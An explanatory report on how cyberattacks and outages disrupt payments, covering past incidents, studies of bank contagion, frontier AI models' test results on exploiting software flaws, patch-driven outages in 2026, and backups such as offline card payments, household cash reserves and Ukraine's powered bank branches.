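Earlier attacks on Iranian petrol stations provide better evidence. In October 2021, an attack disabled the electronic cards that Iranians use to buy rationed petrol at a subsidised price. The oil ministry said that drivers could still buy petrol at the higher, unsubsidised price, so the attack hurt poorer drivers most. In December 2023, another attack disrupted about 70% of the country's petrol stations, according to the oil minister. Predatory Sparrow also claimed responsibility for that attack.

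### Coop, July 2021

The supermarket chain Coop had to close most of its roughly 800 Swedish shops on Saturday 3 July 2021, although Sweden's banks were working normally. Attackers had used software from an American company, Kaseya, to lock the computers of firms around the world. The attack reached Coop through the company that looked after its tills, which was a Kaseya customer, though Coop itself was not.

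Customers could not pay with cash either, because the tills could not record a sale. The Spanish butcher's customers had a similar problem when his scales lost power. Coop's customers could go to another chain, whose tills still worked, but this was probably harder in places where Coop ran the only large shop.

Coop reopened many shops before it had repaired their tills. Customers scanned their own shopping and paid with a phone app. The app had been introduced as a way to avoid queues, and it still worked because it did not need the tills. The remaining shops reopened over the following days. Kaseya did not obtain a key to unlock victims' files until about three weeks after the attack, so a shop that waited for it would have stayed closed for most of July.

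The attack that disabled Coop's tills did not affect anyone's bank balance, so Coop only had to get the tills working again. Nobody has reported any use of AI in the attack.

### How one failure spreads to other banks

None of these cases shows what would happen if attackers stopped one of the largest American banks. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried to estimate the effects in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022). They used records of payments on Fedwire, the system American banks use to send each other large sums in central bank reserves. In their main scenario, one bank can receive payments for a day but cannot send any.

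Suppose Bank A normally sends Bank B $10 billion a day and receives $9.5 billion back, so B usually ends the day $500 million ahead. If A cannot send payments, and B keeps paying because it has not noticed the problem or is obliged to, B ends the day $9.5 billion down. That money sits in A's account, where nobody can use it.

Eisenbach and colleagues then counted the other banks whose reserves would fall unusually low compared with their own past levels. When the attacked bank was one of the five most active, these banks made up 38% of the network on average, weighted by size. Failures that began at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could also impair a significant part of the system, and a shared technology supplier could connect banks that otherwise had little to do with each other.

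The effects grow if frightened banks hold back their own payments. B might stop paying C to protect its reserves, which would leave C with less to pay D. By the study's estimates, the payments lost in this way reach more than 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. Fedwire carries roughly 50 times daily GDP on an ordinary day, so the loss is about a twentieth of its normal traffic.

A bank with unusually low reserves may still have some left, and it may be able to borrow more. The simulation also leaves out some of what the Federal Reserve could do to help. The 38% is therefore best read as the share of the system that would need to react.

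In *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft studied how banks reacted to a cyberattack that disabled an unnamed technology supplier to American banks for several days. Using confidential daily data, they compared banks that relied on the supplier with banks that did not, before and during the attack.

The supplier's customers sent fewer payments over Fedwire, even though the Federal Reserve gave them extra time. This left the banks they would have paid short of reserves, as in the simulation. The disruption spread no further because banks with plenty of reserves used them, while others borrowed from the Federal Reserve or other banks, and they kept making their own payments.

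Spare reserves, somewhere to borrow and longer hours therefore contained the damage. The attack was a smaller shock than losing a top-five bank would be, so it does not show that the same remedies would be enough in that case. They would also help less if an attack damaged the banks' records, because banks, like shopkeepers, need reliable records to judge whom they can lend to.

Neither study covered shops or households. Fedwire mostly carries large payments between banks and businesses, so a family would probably first notice a failure through late wages or a delayed house purchase, while its card still worked at the supermarket.

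### How often do attackers destroy records?

Most attacks that have interrupted payments blocked access to systems, but the records survived. Attackers have also wiped computers at banks several times, but this doesn't necessarily destroy the only record of what customers own.

In April 2011, an attack deleted data on many servers at the South Korean bank Nonghyup. Customers couldn't use cash machines, cards or online banking for days, and some services took weeks to return. The bank also had difficulty recovering some of its card transaction records. South Korean prosecutors blamed North Korea. In March 2013, attackers wiped computers at Nonghyup again and at another bank, Shinhan, which restored its main services the same afternoon.

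Banco de Chile lost the use of about 9,000 computers in May 2018 while thieves took about $10 million from the bank. The damage disrupted its branches, but the bank said customers' accounts were untouched.

There is no confirmed public case of attackers permanently destroying a large bank's account records. The most prominent claim involves Bank Sepah, but the bank's return to service is evidence against it. Banks have good reason to keep quiet about lost data, and nobody maintains a complete public list of attacks, so the true number of cases might not be zero. That number is too uncertain to use for estimating a yearly risk.

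The best evidence on how wrong balances affect customers comes from an accident rather than a cyberattack. In June 2012, a failed software update stopped the British bank RBS from processing payments overnight, so customers of RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank saw out-of-date balances. Wages had arrived but did not appear, and some people missed mortgage payments. The bank kept branches open late and on a Sunday to give people cash. The failure affected more than 6.5 million customers in Britain. Many Ulster Bank customers in Ireland waited weeks for correct balances, even though the bank still had the information it needed to work them out.

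## What does AI change about the risk to payments?

Ghana's central bank blames AI for the attacks there. No one has reported that AI played a part in the older attacks on banks and shops, so attackers can stop people paying without it. AI makes attacks cheaper and quicker to prepare, and lets an attacker reach more targets. Banks can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, but the rush to do so has probably caused some outages in 2026.

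### Cheaper attacks

All large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider get into a system or stop it. Turning such a flaw into a working attack used to take experts days or weeks. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) that could do much of this work by itself. Anthropic released it only to selected partners.

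The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and several other models. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. One test has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, the model has to find a planted flaw and use it to retrieve a hidden token. Mythos completed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any model before it. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a few weeks later, completed 71.4%. If the four levels are about the same size, the gap between the two models is less than one task, so it matters less than how quickly a second company caught up.

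AISI's other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Each model made ten attempts, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 took over the whole network in some of them. However, a test with planted flaws always has something to exploit, which may not be true of a real network, and taking over one simulated company doesn't show that a model could stop a bank's payments. But these results date from April 2026, and newer models are stronger.

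Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos and about a fifth as much with GPT-5.5. With cheap models such as DeepSeek, it could cost as little as $50 to $100. But these are prices per attempt, and an attacker also pays for the failures:

cost of one success = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

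If Mythos succeeded once in five attempts, each success would cost $25,000 to $50,000. Attempts that cost $100 each but worked once in 1,000 times would cost more per success, at $100,000. The bulletin gives no success rate for DeepSeek, so $50 can't be taken as the price of breaking into a bank. Even $100,000 is far less than the roughly $10 million that thieves took from Banco de Chile in 2018.

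Cheap models are a particular worry when they are open-weight, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The developer then cannot detect attackers or cut them off. In November the head of a technology company told a panel that open-source models now had Mythos-level capabilities, according to Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026). That is an executive's opinion, not a test result, but it would be surprising if open-source models stayed behind Mythos for long.

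### Less time to repair a flaw

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), which the EU board adopted on 25 June, is largely about how AI shortens the time available to repair software flaws. When researchers find a flaw, they usually give the software's maker 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. This worked while researchers rarely found flaws and attackers needed days or weeks to exploit them. AI models can now exploit a flaw in minutes or hours. A bank that installs repairs once a month could therefore be exposed for weeks.

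Intruders also move faster once they are inside a network. The security company CrowdStrike found that they took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer to others, 65% less than a year earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF paper by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), cites this figure. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, and the average does not show how much of the change is due to AI.

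According to the IMF paper, the main danger to the financial system is the scale of attacks rather than any new kind of attack. Banks use many of the same operating systems, cloud services and free software libraries, so a flaw in one of these exposes every bank that uses it. Suppose 40 banks run the same payment software and each needs 30 days to fix a flaw in it. Attackers who need ten days per bank can break into three in that time. If AI cuts the work to six hours per bank, they can break into all 40 in ten days.

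Poorer countries use the same global software, often with less money and fewer specialists to repair it. Adrian and colleagues expect banks in these countries to stay exposed for longer, although they note that AI is less effective against custom-built systems, which some of these banks use.

The ESRB raised its rating of the risk of a cyberattack disrupting the whole financial system from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). These ratings are the board's judgement, and nobody has a sound way to estimate the yearly probability of such an attack.

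### The patching problem

Banks have many more patches, which are updates that repair flaws, to install than they used to. Aldasoro and colleagues count almost 20 critical flaws reported per day after 1 April 2026, compared with ten per day in 2022–25. Some of the increase may be because the software industry has grown and more people are looking for flaws. In November, Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws of all kinds, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

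Banks normally test a patch before installing it, because it may change software that other systems depend on. The ESRB points out that if too many critical patches arrive at once, a bank must either leave some flaws open or test less and risk an outage. Put as an inequality, the bank should skip full testing if

a × A > b × B

where a is the chance that somebody exploits the flaw while the tests are running, A the cost of a break-in, b the extra chance that an untested patch causes an outage, and B the cost of that outage.

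Suppose that delaying a patch to test it leaves a bank with a 0.5% chance of a break-in costing 200 million euros, an expected loss of 1 million. Skipping the tests adds a 2% chance of an outage costing 20 million, an expected loss of 400,000, so the bank should skip them. But if it makes the same choice for 50 patches, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even though each choice was right.

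Banks could avoid much of this if they knew which flaws attackers would use. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counts 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. He therefore argues for working out which flaws need attention first. This is good advice, but the ranking is a forecast, and banks have little time to correct a wrong forecast when attackers can exploit a flaw within hours.

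Bank of America assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to work on flaws that Mythos and similar models found, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026). Few banks could do the same, and the ESRB worries that the least equipped institutions could affect the stability of the whole system because they are connected to other institutions.

### Did patching cause the November outages?

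On Monday 16 November 2026, thousands of customers of several large American banks reported trouble with their online accounts and with Zelle, a service for sending money to friends and family. The cause was a fault at JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank. The bank's spokesman blamed a software bug in a hardware system on its premises and said "it is not cyber-related" (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). Other banks' systems were working, and their customers had delays only when dealing with Chase.

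JPMorgan said that customers kept access to their accounts and that transactions were normal again by the evening, according to the Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*. But some customers had seen a message that services were unavailable, so not everyone had full access throughout. The outage affected availability for less than a day, and there is no sign that anyone's balance was wrong.

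Microsoft's email, the American air traffic network, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had failures in the week of the outage. Officials said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that anyone had attacked these systems, and several people blamed patching. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's system had not come back up properly after it installed patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, also attributed the recent banking glitches to real-time security patching related to AI. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages*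 (2026) cites a newspaper report that Wall Street executives had told members of Congress the same.

The evidence about JPMorgan is thin. Its spokesman mentioned a bug but not a patch, Moynihan runs a competitor, and the newspaper relied on three unnamed sources. The other failures add little evidence. The air traffic failure followed work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer, and has not said what the fix was for. Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

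So patching under pressure appears to have caused the NSA's outage and may have caused JPMorgan's. The cause of an outage affects how long it lasts. A bank that has broken its own system can often undo the last change, but after an attack it first has to make sure the intruder has gone. This is partly why Ghana's interbank services stayed off for days.

### What the ECB has asked banks to do

In a letter of 7 July 2026, the ECB told the large banks it supervises to assess their exposure to AI-enabled attacks and submit a plan by 31 October. The order also covered the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, said in a speech on 7 December that the ECB was reviewing the plans and would share its findings and examples of good practice with the industry (Data Governance Signal, *ECB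 reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*).

The ECB's latest annual review found weaknesses in cybersecurity and other technology at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters got poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Both figures suggest that banks have plenty to fix, but the scores are stronger evidence, because a supervisor who looks closely at a large bank will nearly always find some weakness.

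The plans also cover banks individually, although much of the danger comes from software and suppliers they share. The ESRB says efforts by single institutions will not be enough. It wants AI companies, software makers and the volunteers who maintain free software to take part, but bank supervisors have little power over most of them.

### Will defenders gain more in the end?

There is a good case that AI will help defenders more than attackers. Once everyone has installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw and have to find another. Software makers can also search their code for flaws before releasing it. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who is now a partner at an investment firm, told Reuters that AI was a "more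 valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers.

The ESRB accepts that frontier models will strengthen defences, but expects the gains to arrive gradually over the next few years and the attackers to have the advantage until then. The reason is easiest to see from a rough formula:

known flaws still open = flaws found per month × months needed to repair each one

Suppose a bank's software contains 1,200 hidden flaws. People find ten a month and repairs take three months, so about 30 flaws are known but unrepaired at any time. Then AI starts finding 100 a month. The number of known, unrepaired flaws rises to about 300 and stays there until there are none left to find, after about a year. The bank is in much more danger during that year, but ends up much safer than it would have been without AI. If it could cut its repair time to one month, the number of known, unrepaired flaws would peak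 at about 100.

In practice, the flaws may never run out, because programmers keep adding new code and a better model may find flaws that the last one missed. Aldasoro and colleagues call it an open question whether the number of fixes will fall again. They also note that attackers may gain more even if both sides adopt AI at the same pace, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. Fixing flaws also takes longer than finding them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was not as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them.

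The Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) warned against alarmism in the spring and saw no evidence of an immediate threat to the whole system. It argued that attackers could cause a crisis only if they hit several banks at once or a widely used supplier, did severe damage and sustained it. This is compatible with the ESRB's warning, because a crisis can become more likely while still needing several things to go wrong together. The main disagreement is about how long the dangerous period will last, and nobody has good evidence on that.

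### Which past episodes are a fair guide?

An AI-enabled attack that met those conditions would probably come without warning and affect several banks at once. It might also happen again and leave people unsure of their balances. Each of these has happened before, but never all together.

| Episode | Warning | Who lost service | Repeated? | Bank balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1970 | Two months of short hours | Customers of the main banks | One of three closures in ten years | Sound |
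| Cyprus, 2013 | Very little | Customers of all banks | No | Accurate, but depositors feared a levy |
| Greece, 2015 | Months | Customers of all banks, in part | No | Accurate, but repayment in doubt |
| Spain, 2025 | None | Nearly everyone on the mainland | No | Sound |
| Venezuela, 2019 | None | Most of the country | Several times in a month | Accurate, but losing value |
| RBS, 2012 | None | Customers of one group | No | Out of date, for some people for weeks |
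| Ghana, 2026 | None | Customers of at least six banks | Not yet | Sound, according to the central bank |

The popular favourite, Ireland, is one of the weaker matches.

### No warning

The Irish and the Greeks had time to prepare. An attack would leave none, so both countries are poor guides to the first week.

Spain's blackout is a better comparison, since people there had only the notes they were already carrying. But Spanish shops also lost their lights, scales and tills. These would still work in an attack on banks, as they did in Canada, so shops could stay open for customers with cash. The 55% fall in card payments in Spain is therefore a poor estimate of how much trade an attack would stop. Card payments might fall by more than 55%, and total sales by less.

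People would also know less about what was happening. Everyone in Madrid could see that the power was off, while Ghanaians waited two days for the central bank to confirm the attacks. A shopkeeper deciding whether to let someone pay tomorrow needs some idea of whether the bank will be working by then.

### Several banks at once

If one bank fails, a customer with an account at another can use that bank's card instead. This is good protection only if the two banks fail independently. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If half of each bank's risk comes from a shared supplier, the chance that both fail is about 0.5%, or 50 times higher. AI makes the second case more relevant because it can find and exploit the same flaw at both banks before either repairs it.

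Banks lose some of their own protection in the same way. Spare reserves and borrowing limited the damage from the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied. But if more banks are in trouble, fewer can lend to the others, and the central bank has to lend more.

People still do better when they have a way to pay that does not depend on whatever has failed. Canadians used credit cards while their debit network was down, and most of Ghana's mobile money kept working. But choosing the right backup takes some luck. An Irish firm could see which banks were closed and open an account at another. Today, hardly any customers know which software their bank shares with its rivals, and supervisors don't fully know either, according to Adrian and colleagues.

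### Attackers can come back

Unlike a flood or a power cut, an attacker can adapt to how people respond. An attacker with other flaws left to exploit can try again after the bank repairs the first one, or target the payment service that everyone has just switched to. This is more likely when attempts take little effort, although each attempt also gives police and security agencies more evidence.

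People get better at using a substitute that pays the seller immediately, but sellers who have to wait for their money, and don't get all of it, become less willing each time. Indian shops kept their phone wallets and some Venezuelan shops kept pricing in dollars, so they would have coped better the next time. Many Irish businesses were refusing cheques by 1976.

People also need time to refill their cash reserves after an outage. Spaniards were still refilling theirs two days after the blackout. A family that keeps 100 euros at home and spends 25 a day has 25 left after a three-day outage. If another attack comes before the family can get to a cash machine, that money lasts one day. A reserve that is large enough for one outage may be too small for a second soon after, so people's protection depends on how quickly they can refill their reserves as well as how much they keep.

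### When people doubt their balances

Attackers could make people doubt a bank's records by altering only a small share of them. They might change a few thousand balances and claim to have changed millions. The bank would then have to prove that the rest were right, perhaps while its customers were reading convincing forged evidence that they were wrong. Adrian and colleagues warn that AI makes such disinformation cheap to produce in bulk, and that it could damage trust in payments.

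Some customers would move their money after a cyberattack. The Banco de España cites research on small banks that links cyberattacks to deposit withdrawals, with customers sometimes moving the money to banks that only seem safer. If several banks were attacked at once, customers would have fewer places to move their deposits, so more of them would want cash. The authorities might then have to limit withdrawals, as they did in Cyprus and Greece.

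Cyprus is probably the best guide to how suppliers would behave. Many suppliers there stopped giving credit within days. The RBS failure is a more hopeful precedent, since the bank eventually corrected its customers' balances. People could also trust that it was an accident, and other British banks were working normally.

Irish shop credit would mostly fail this test, because it relied on deposits that nobody doubted. Publicans could still let regulars they knew to have a steady wage owe them for a few days' food and drink. Supplying a month's worth on credit would be much harder, because the customers' employers would also be paying those wages from bank accounts.

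## What backups exist for cards, accounts and cash?

Most central banks in a survey of 25 said that their countries had little to fall back on if electronic payments stopped. OMFIF, a think tank that studies central banks, ran the survey with the company Giesecke+Devrient and published the results on 1 December 2026. Over 70% of the banks called a 24-hour outage a critical or significant threat to financial stability, and 92% said that offline payments were unavailable or limited.

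News reports differ on what the survey asked. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) and *Digitales Zentralbankgeld* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) describe an outage at the country's largest payment provider. *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques* (Jones, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a total failure of the main payment systems, which would be much worse. It also quotes a sentence from the survey report that refers to private-sector systems, so the question was probably about the single provider.

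For offline payments, the central banks' choices were roughly "widely available", "limited or proprietary" and "not available". 8% chose "widely available", and the rest split evenly between the other two. These percentages fit 24 answers, split two, 11 and 11, so a single central bank could move a result by four points. Jones reports that existing schemes often allow only urgent purchases such as food, medicine and fuel, so even a well-prepared country could count as "limited". The question seems to concern digital payments, so the other 92% of answers do not mean that people would have no way to pay.

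Giesecke+Devrient sells banknotes and payment technology, including systems for central bank digital money, so it would benefit if governments spent more on backups. That is a reason to treat the report's recommendations with more caution than the central banks' answers.

The backups that exist deal with different failures:

| Backup | What it helps with | How long it lasts | Main cost | Used in earnest? |
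|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline cards | Lost connections | Up to seven days in Sweden and Denmark | Purchases that customers cannot cover | By some large Spanish shops in 2025 |
| Cash at home | Any failure of electronic payment | A few days | Lost interest and risk of theft | Yes, in most of the outages |
| Duty to accept cash | The same | While customers have notes | Cash handling in shops | Little evidence so far |
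| Powered bank branches | Power and network failures | While fuel and notes arrive | Generators, spare connections and staff | Yes, in Ukraine |
| Fallback settlement | Failure of the system between banks | Hours to days | A second system and regular practice | Rarely |
| Protected copies of accounts | Lost or altered records | Until the bank has rebuilt its books | Storage and testing | No confirmed case at a large bank |

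### How a card pays without its bank

When the connection fails, the customer puts the card into the terminal and types the PIN. The terminal checks a digital signature to confirm that the card is genuine, and the chip checks the PIN. If the bank has switched on the offline function, the chip can then approve the purchase by itself. According to *Offline payments*, a guide from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, the terminal saves the payment and sends it to the shop's bank or payment firm once the connection returns. The shop gets its money and the customer's account is debited only after the payment has been sent.

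Neither the chip nor the terminal can see the account balance. The chip only keeps a running total of what the customer has spent offline. In a simplified form, it approves a purchase if

a ≤ F and S + a ≤ L

where a is the price, F the most that one offline purchase may cost, S the total spent offline so far, and L the card's overall offline limit. S returns to zero the next time the card makes a payment with the bank's live approval.

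The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), a memo on an agreement with banks, card networks and shops, sets F at 2,000 kronor (about 200 euros) or more. L must cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases, and each bank agrees the exact amount with the Riksbank.

Suppose L is 3,000 kronor. A customer spends 900 on Monday and 1,300 on Wednesday, a total of 2,200. On Friday the chip will refuse a purchase of 1,000, because the total would be 3,200, but it will allow one of 800.

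If a customer has 1,000 kronor in the account on Monday and spends 2,200 offline by Wednesday, the bank that issued the card must still pay for the purchases within the limits, and the customer then owes the bank 1,200. Because offline purchases can overdraw an account, the Swedish scheme excludes people under 18 and others whose banks will not let them overdraw.

For the shop, a stored card payment is much like an Irish cheque of 1970, except that a bank has promised in advance to honour it. The shop therefore faces almost none of the bad payments that worried Irish traders more each month. But it still has to wait for its money. If it sells 100,000 kronor of food a day by card, after a week it will have 700,000 kronor of payments stored in its terminals and nothing new in its bank account. Its suppliers will have to give it credit, which suppliers in Cyprus refused to do.

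The offline limit is easier to restore than cash. After an outage, an ordinary card purchase resets the chip, while people who have run out of cash must find a cash machine. If a second attack follows two days later, a customer who has since bought groceries by card has the full limit again.

Offline cards help less if the connection works but the customer's bank does not. The card network can then sometimes approve purchases in the bank's place, which the industry calls stand-in processing. The bank has to choose the settings for this beforehand, and Visa's *Furthering digital payment resilience in Europe* lists those settings as an issue in France. If attackers have altered the bank's records, the purchase can still go through at the till, but the bank will not know whether the customer could afford it. The terminals would still hold a separate record of what people spent, which the bank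 could use to repair its own.

All this needs a working terminal and till, so an offline card would not have helped the Spanish butcher whose scales had lost power.

### Did Sweden meet its deadline?

The Riksbank wanted Swedes to be able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during data outages of up to seven days from 1 July 2026. The goal covered at least all adults with cards from the six banks under the Riksbank's emergency rules. In March 2025, according to Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*, offline payment was limited and did not work at all for contactless cards or phone wallets.

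The scheme started on time. The Riksbank's launch-day announcement, *Offline card payments* (2026), lists seven card issuers, both big card networks, four payment firms and the main grocery and pharmacy chains. So Sweden broadly met its target, with some gaps. The function covers only "the vast majority" of these banks' adult cards, and customers can buy fuel only at manned petrol stations. They also need their physical card and PIN, although many are used to tapping a card or phone.

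The announcement does not include the number of terminals that were ready or the number of older cards that still had a low limit. Banks can raise that limit by sending the chip an update or replacing the card. There are no reports so far of Swedes relying on the scheme in a large outage.

Denmark and Iceland have taken slightly different approaches:

| | Sweden | Denmark | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
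| Works with | Chip card and PIN | Cards and phone wallets | Chip card and PIN |
| Limit | 2,000 kronor or more per purchase, and about a week's essentials per card | Not announced in the reports | 50,000 krónur per card, about 350 euros, or more if the issuer allows |
| Where | Food shops, pharmacies and manned petrol stations | Grocery chains and pharmacies | Shops selling necessities |
| Started | July 2026 | Pilot, due to be complete by the end of 2026 | July 2026 |

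The Danish details come from O'Dwyer's *Denmark Readies Emergency Reserve Bank*. The Danish scheme accepts phones, which makes it more useful to people who have stopped carrying cards, as long as their phones are charged. In Iceland, according to RegAlert's *Offline card payments* (2026), people with cards issued before July must make a payment with their PIN to switch on offline payments. People who always tap may find during an outage that they have never done this.

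Norway started from a better position because its own debit card network, BankAxept, has had an offline fallback for years. The Bank of Finland announced work on offline card payments in 2025. Authorities in the Baltic states are also preparing payment systems for power and telecoms failures, as Thiffault (2026) reports in *Estonia readies banks for infrastructure attacks, deputy says*.

Sweden's next project is an offline version of Swish, a popular service for paying by phone. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) says the central bank has begun studying the idea with Swish and the banks that own it, partly to strengthen national sovereignty. Swish is Swedish, whereas the card scheme depends on two American companies, Visa and Mastercard.

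None of these schemes is fully offline, because the money moves only after the connection returns. According to Tronco, Federal Reserve staff said in August 2024 that they had found no fully offline digital payment system in regular use. Central banks hope to build one using digital money stored on a card or phone.

### How much cash should people keep?

Several central banks have advised households to keep enough cash for a few days. In May 2025 the Dutch central bank suggested 70 euros per adult and 30 per child, to cover 72 hours. In March 2026 the Riksbank's governor, Thedéen, recommended 1,000 kronor (about 90 euros) in *Measures needed to reduce vulnerability and increase inclusion in the payments market* (2026). This amount is per adult, according to the full report. Around the first anniversary of the blackout, the Banco de España suggested 70 to 100 euros per household member, according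 to GPA's *Banco de España advises households to keep a cash reserve* (2026).

At an interest rate of 2%, keeping 100 euros in cash at home costs only two euros a year in lost interest, plus some risk of theft. It helps with nearly every kind of failure except a shortage of usable notes, and it works even if the bank has lost its records. People in Spain, Canada and Puerto Rico relied on notes they had at home.

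The reserve only helps if people build it up beforehand. For Spain's 49 million people, 70 to 100 euros each is 3.4 to 4.9 billion euros in total. Banks could supply that fairly easily over a year, but cash machines could not pay it out on the afternoon of an attack. According to Jones, the OMFIF report warns that machines and cash deliveries might not cope with a sudden surge in demand as people use less cash in normal times.

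Small notes and coins are worth including, since shops ran short of change in Ireland, Cyprus and Gaza.

Thedéen also recommends having a phone payment service and two cards from different networks. A customer with a Visa card and a Mastercard can still pay if one network fails. If both cards draw on the same bank, neither will help when that bank fails, so it would be better to get them from different banks, although those banks may still share a supplier.

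People without savings can't easily follow this advice. A family of four would need to set aside up to 400 euros. An offline card with an overdraft may be more useful to a household that runs out of money before payday, if its bank will issue one.

### Making sure that shops take it

Keeping cash at home helps only if shops accept it. A Swedish law that took effect on 1 July 2026, the day the offline card scheme began, requires food shops and pharmacies with a staffed till to accept cash up to a limit (Yttergren, 2026, *Ny kontantlag i matbutiker 1 juli 2026*). The Swiss public broadcaster SRF reports in *Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen* that the government wanted to prepare for crises and help people who depend on cash, but that cash is not making a real comeback.

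The exception for unstaffed tills is fairly big, because a shop could avoid the duty by having only self-service tills. The day before the law took effect, Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported on a food shop that openly refused cash despite it.

Norway strengthened its rules on accepting cash in October 2024. Customers can generally insist on paying cash in staffed shops for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner. Denmark has long had a similar rule, with exceptions for unstaffed places and for the risk of robbery at night.

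The duty to accept cash costs shops money all year round. They have to keep change, count the takings and pay someone to collect them, and the fewer customers use cash, the more each cash sale costs. Without a rule, each shop can save money by dropping cash and relying on other shops to keep accepting it, so there may be no shops left that take cash during an outage.

When a ransomware attack hit the American payment processor BridgePay in February 2026, Tronco reports that some shops and local governments could accept only cash, which required them to have kept a way of handling it. But a legal duty to accept cash does not guarantee that a shop can sell without its computers, as Coop's customers found in 2021. Any such rule could also require shops to keep a printed price list and a receipt book, at little cost.

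### Ukraine's powered branches

Ukraine has tested the more expensive alternative of keeping some bank branches running. After Russia began attacking the power grid in the autumn of 2022, the National Bank of Ukraine and the commercial banks set up a shared network called Power Banking. Its branches have generators or large batteries, backup communications links and extra deliveries of cash. During a long power cut, people can withdraw cash, make transfers and exchange currency there, and use another bank's cash machine if their own bank's branch is shut.

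The network began with the largest banks and grew to more than 2,000 branches, without trying to power every branch in the country. If four banks have branches on the same square, one generator can serve all their customers as long as the cash machine it powers accepts every bank's cards. Sharing is probably the easiest part of the system to copy, since it costs far less than fuel and batteries for all four branches.

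Ukrainians have used these branches through several winters of power cuts, but how much trade the network saved is unclear. This is because the banks stayed solvent, most people had cards, mobile data often survived, and nobody has published a comparison of towns with and without a powered branch.

In December 2023, a cyberattack brought down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. Some card terminals and cash machines lost their connection because they used Kyivstar SIM cards. As with the Rogers outage in Canada, the remedy is a second connection from another company, because a generator cannot restore a failed mobile network.

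Few countries at peace will pay for thousands of powered branches. Sweden instead requires the companies that matter most for payments to be able to keep operating in a crisis, according to another part of the Riksbank report. The rules cover banks, payment services, electronic identification, and the companies that store, count and transport cash. Including the cash companies is sensible, because a cash machine with power is still useless once it runs out of notes.

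### When banks cannot pay each other

Offline cards and cash let shops keep selling, but banks eventually need to settle what they owe each other. They usually do this through a real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system, which moves central bank money between them one payment at a time.

Central Banking's *Number of unplanned outages in RTGS systems doubles* reports that 38 central banks averaged 2.2 unplanned outages of their real-time gross settlement (RTGS) systems over a year, up from an average of one at 40 central banks in the previous survey. The doubling may be partly chance, because the respondents changed between the surveys and a few bad cases can raise an average.

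Most outages last hours. *Central banks fear cyberattacks could shut down global payment systems* (Mark, 2026) relays three examples from the International Monetary Fund. The euro area's payment system was down for about 11 hours in 2020, and several Federal Reserve services were down for about three hours in 2021. In Lesotho, a cyberattack disrupted payments between banks for more than a week in 2023. The attack caused the longest disruption, which fits the difference between accidents and attacks seen elsewhere, though three cases are too few to prove it.

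The usual backup is a second computer centre with an up-to-date copy of everything. It protects against a fire or a power cut, but it runs the same software, so it may have the same fault. Some central banks, including the euro area's, therefore keep a simpler, separately built system that can handle only the most urgent payments.

A backup system that can handle only a few payments protects the banking system before it helps people waiting for wages. Suppose a bank has 20,000 payments waiting, worth 10 billion euros, and 50 of them account for 8 billion. Staff can put those 50 through the backup and settle 80% of the value, which will probably prevent other banks from running short of money. But the people and firms expecting the other 19,950 payments still have to wait.

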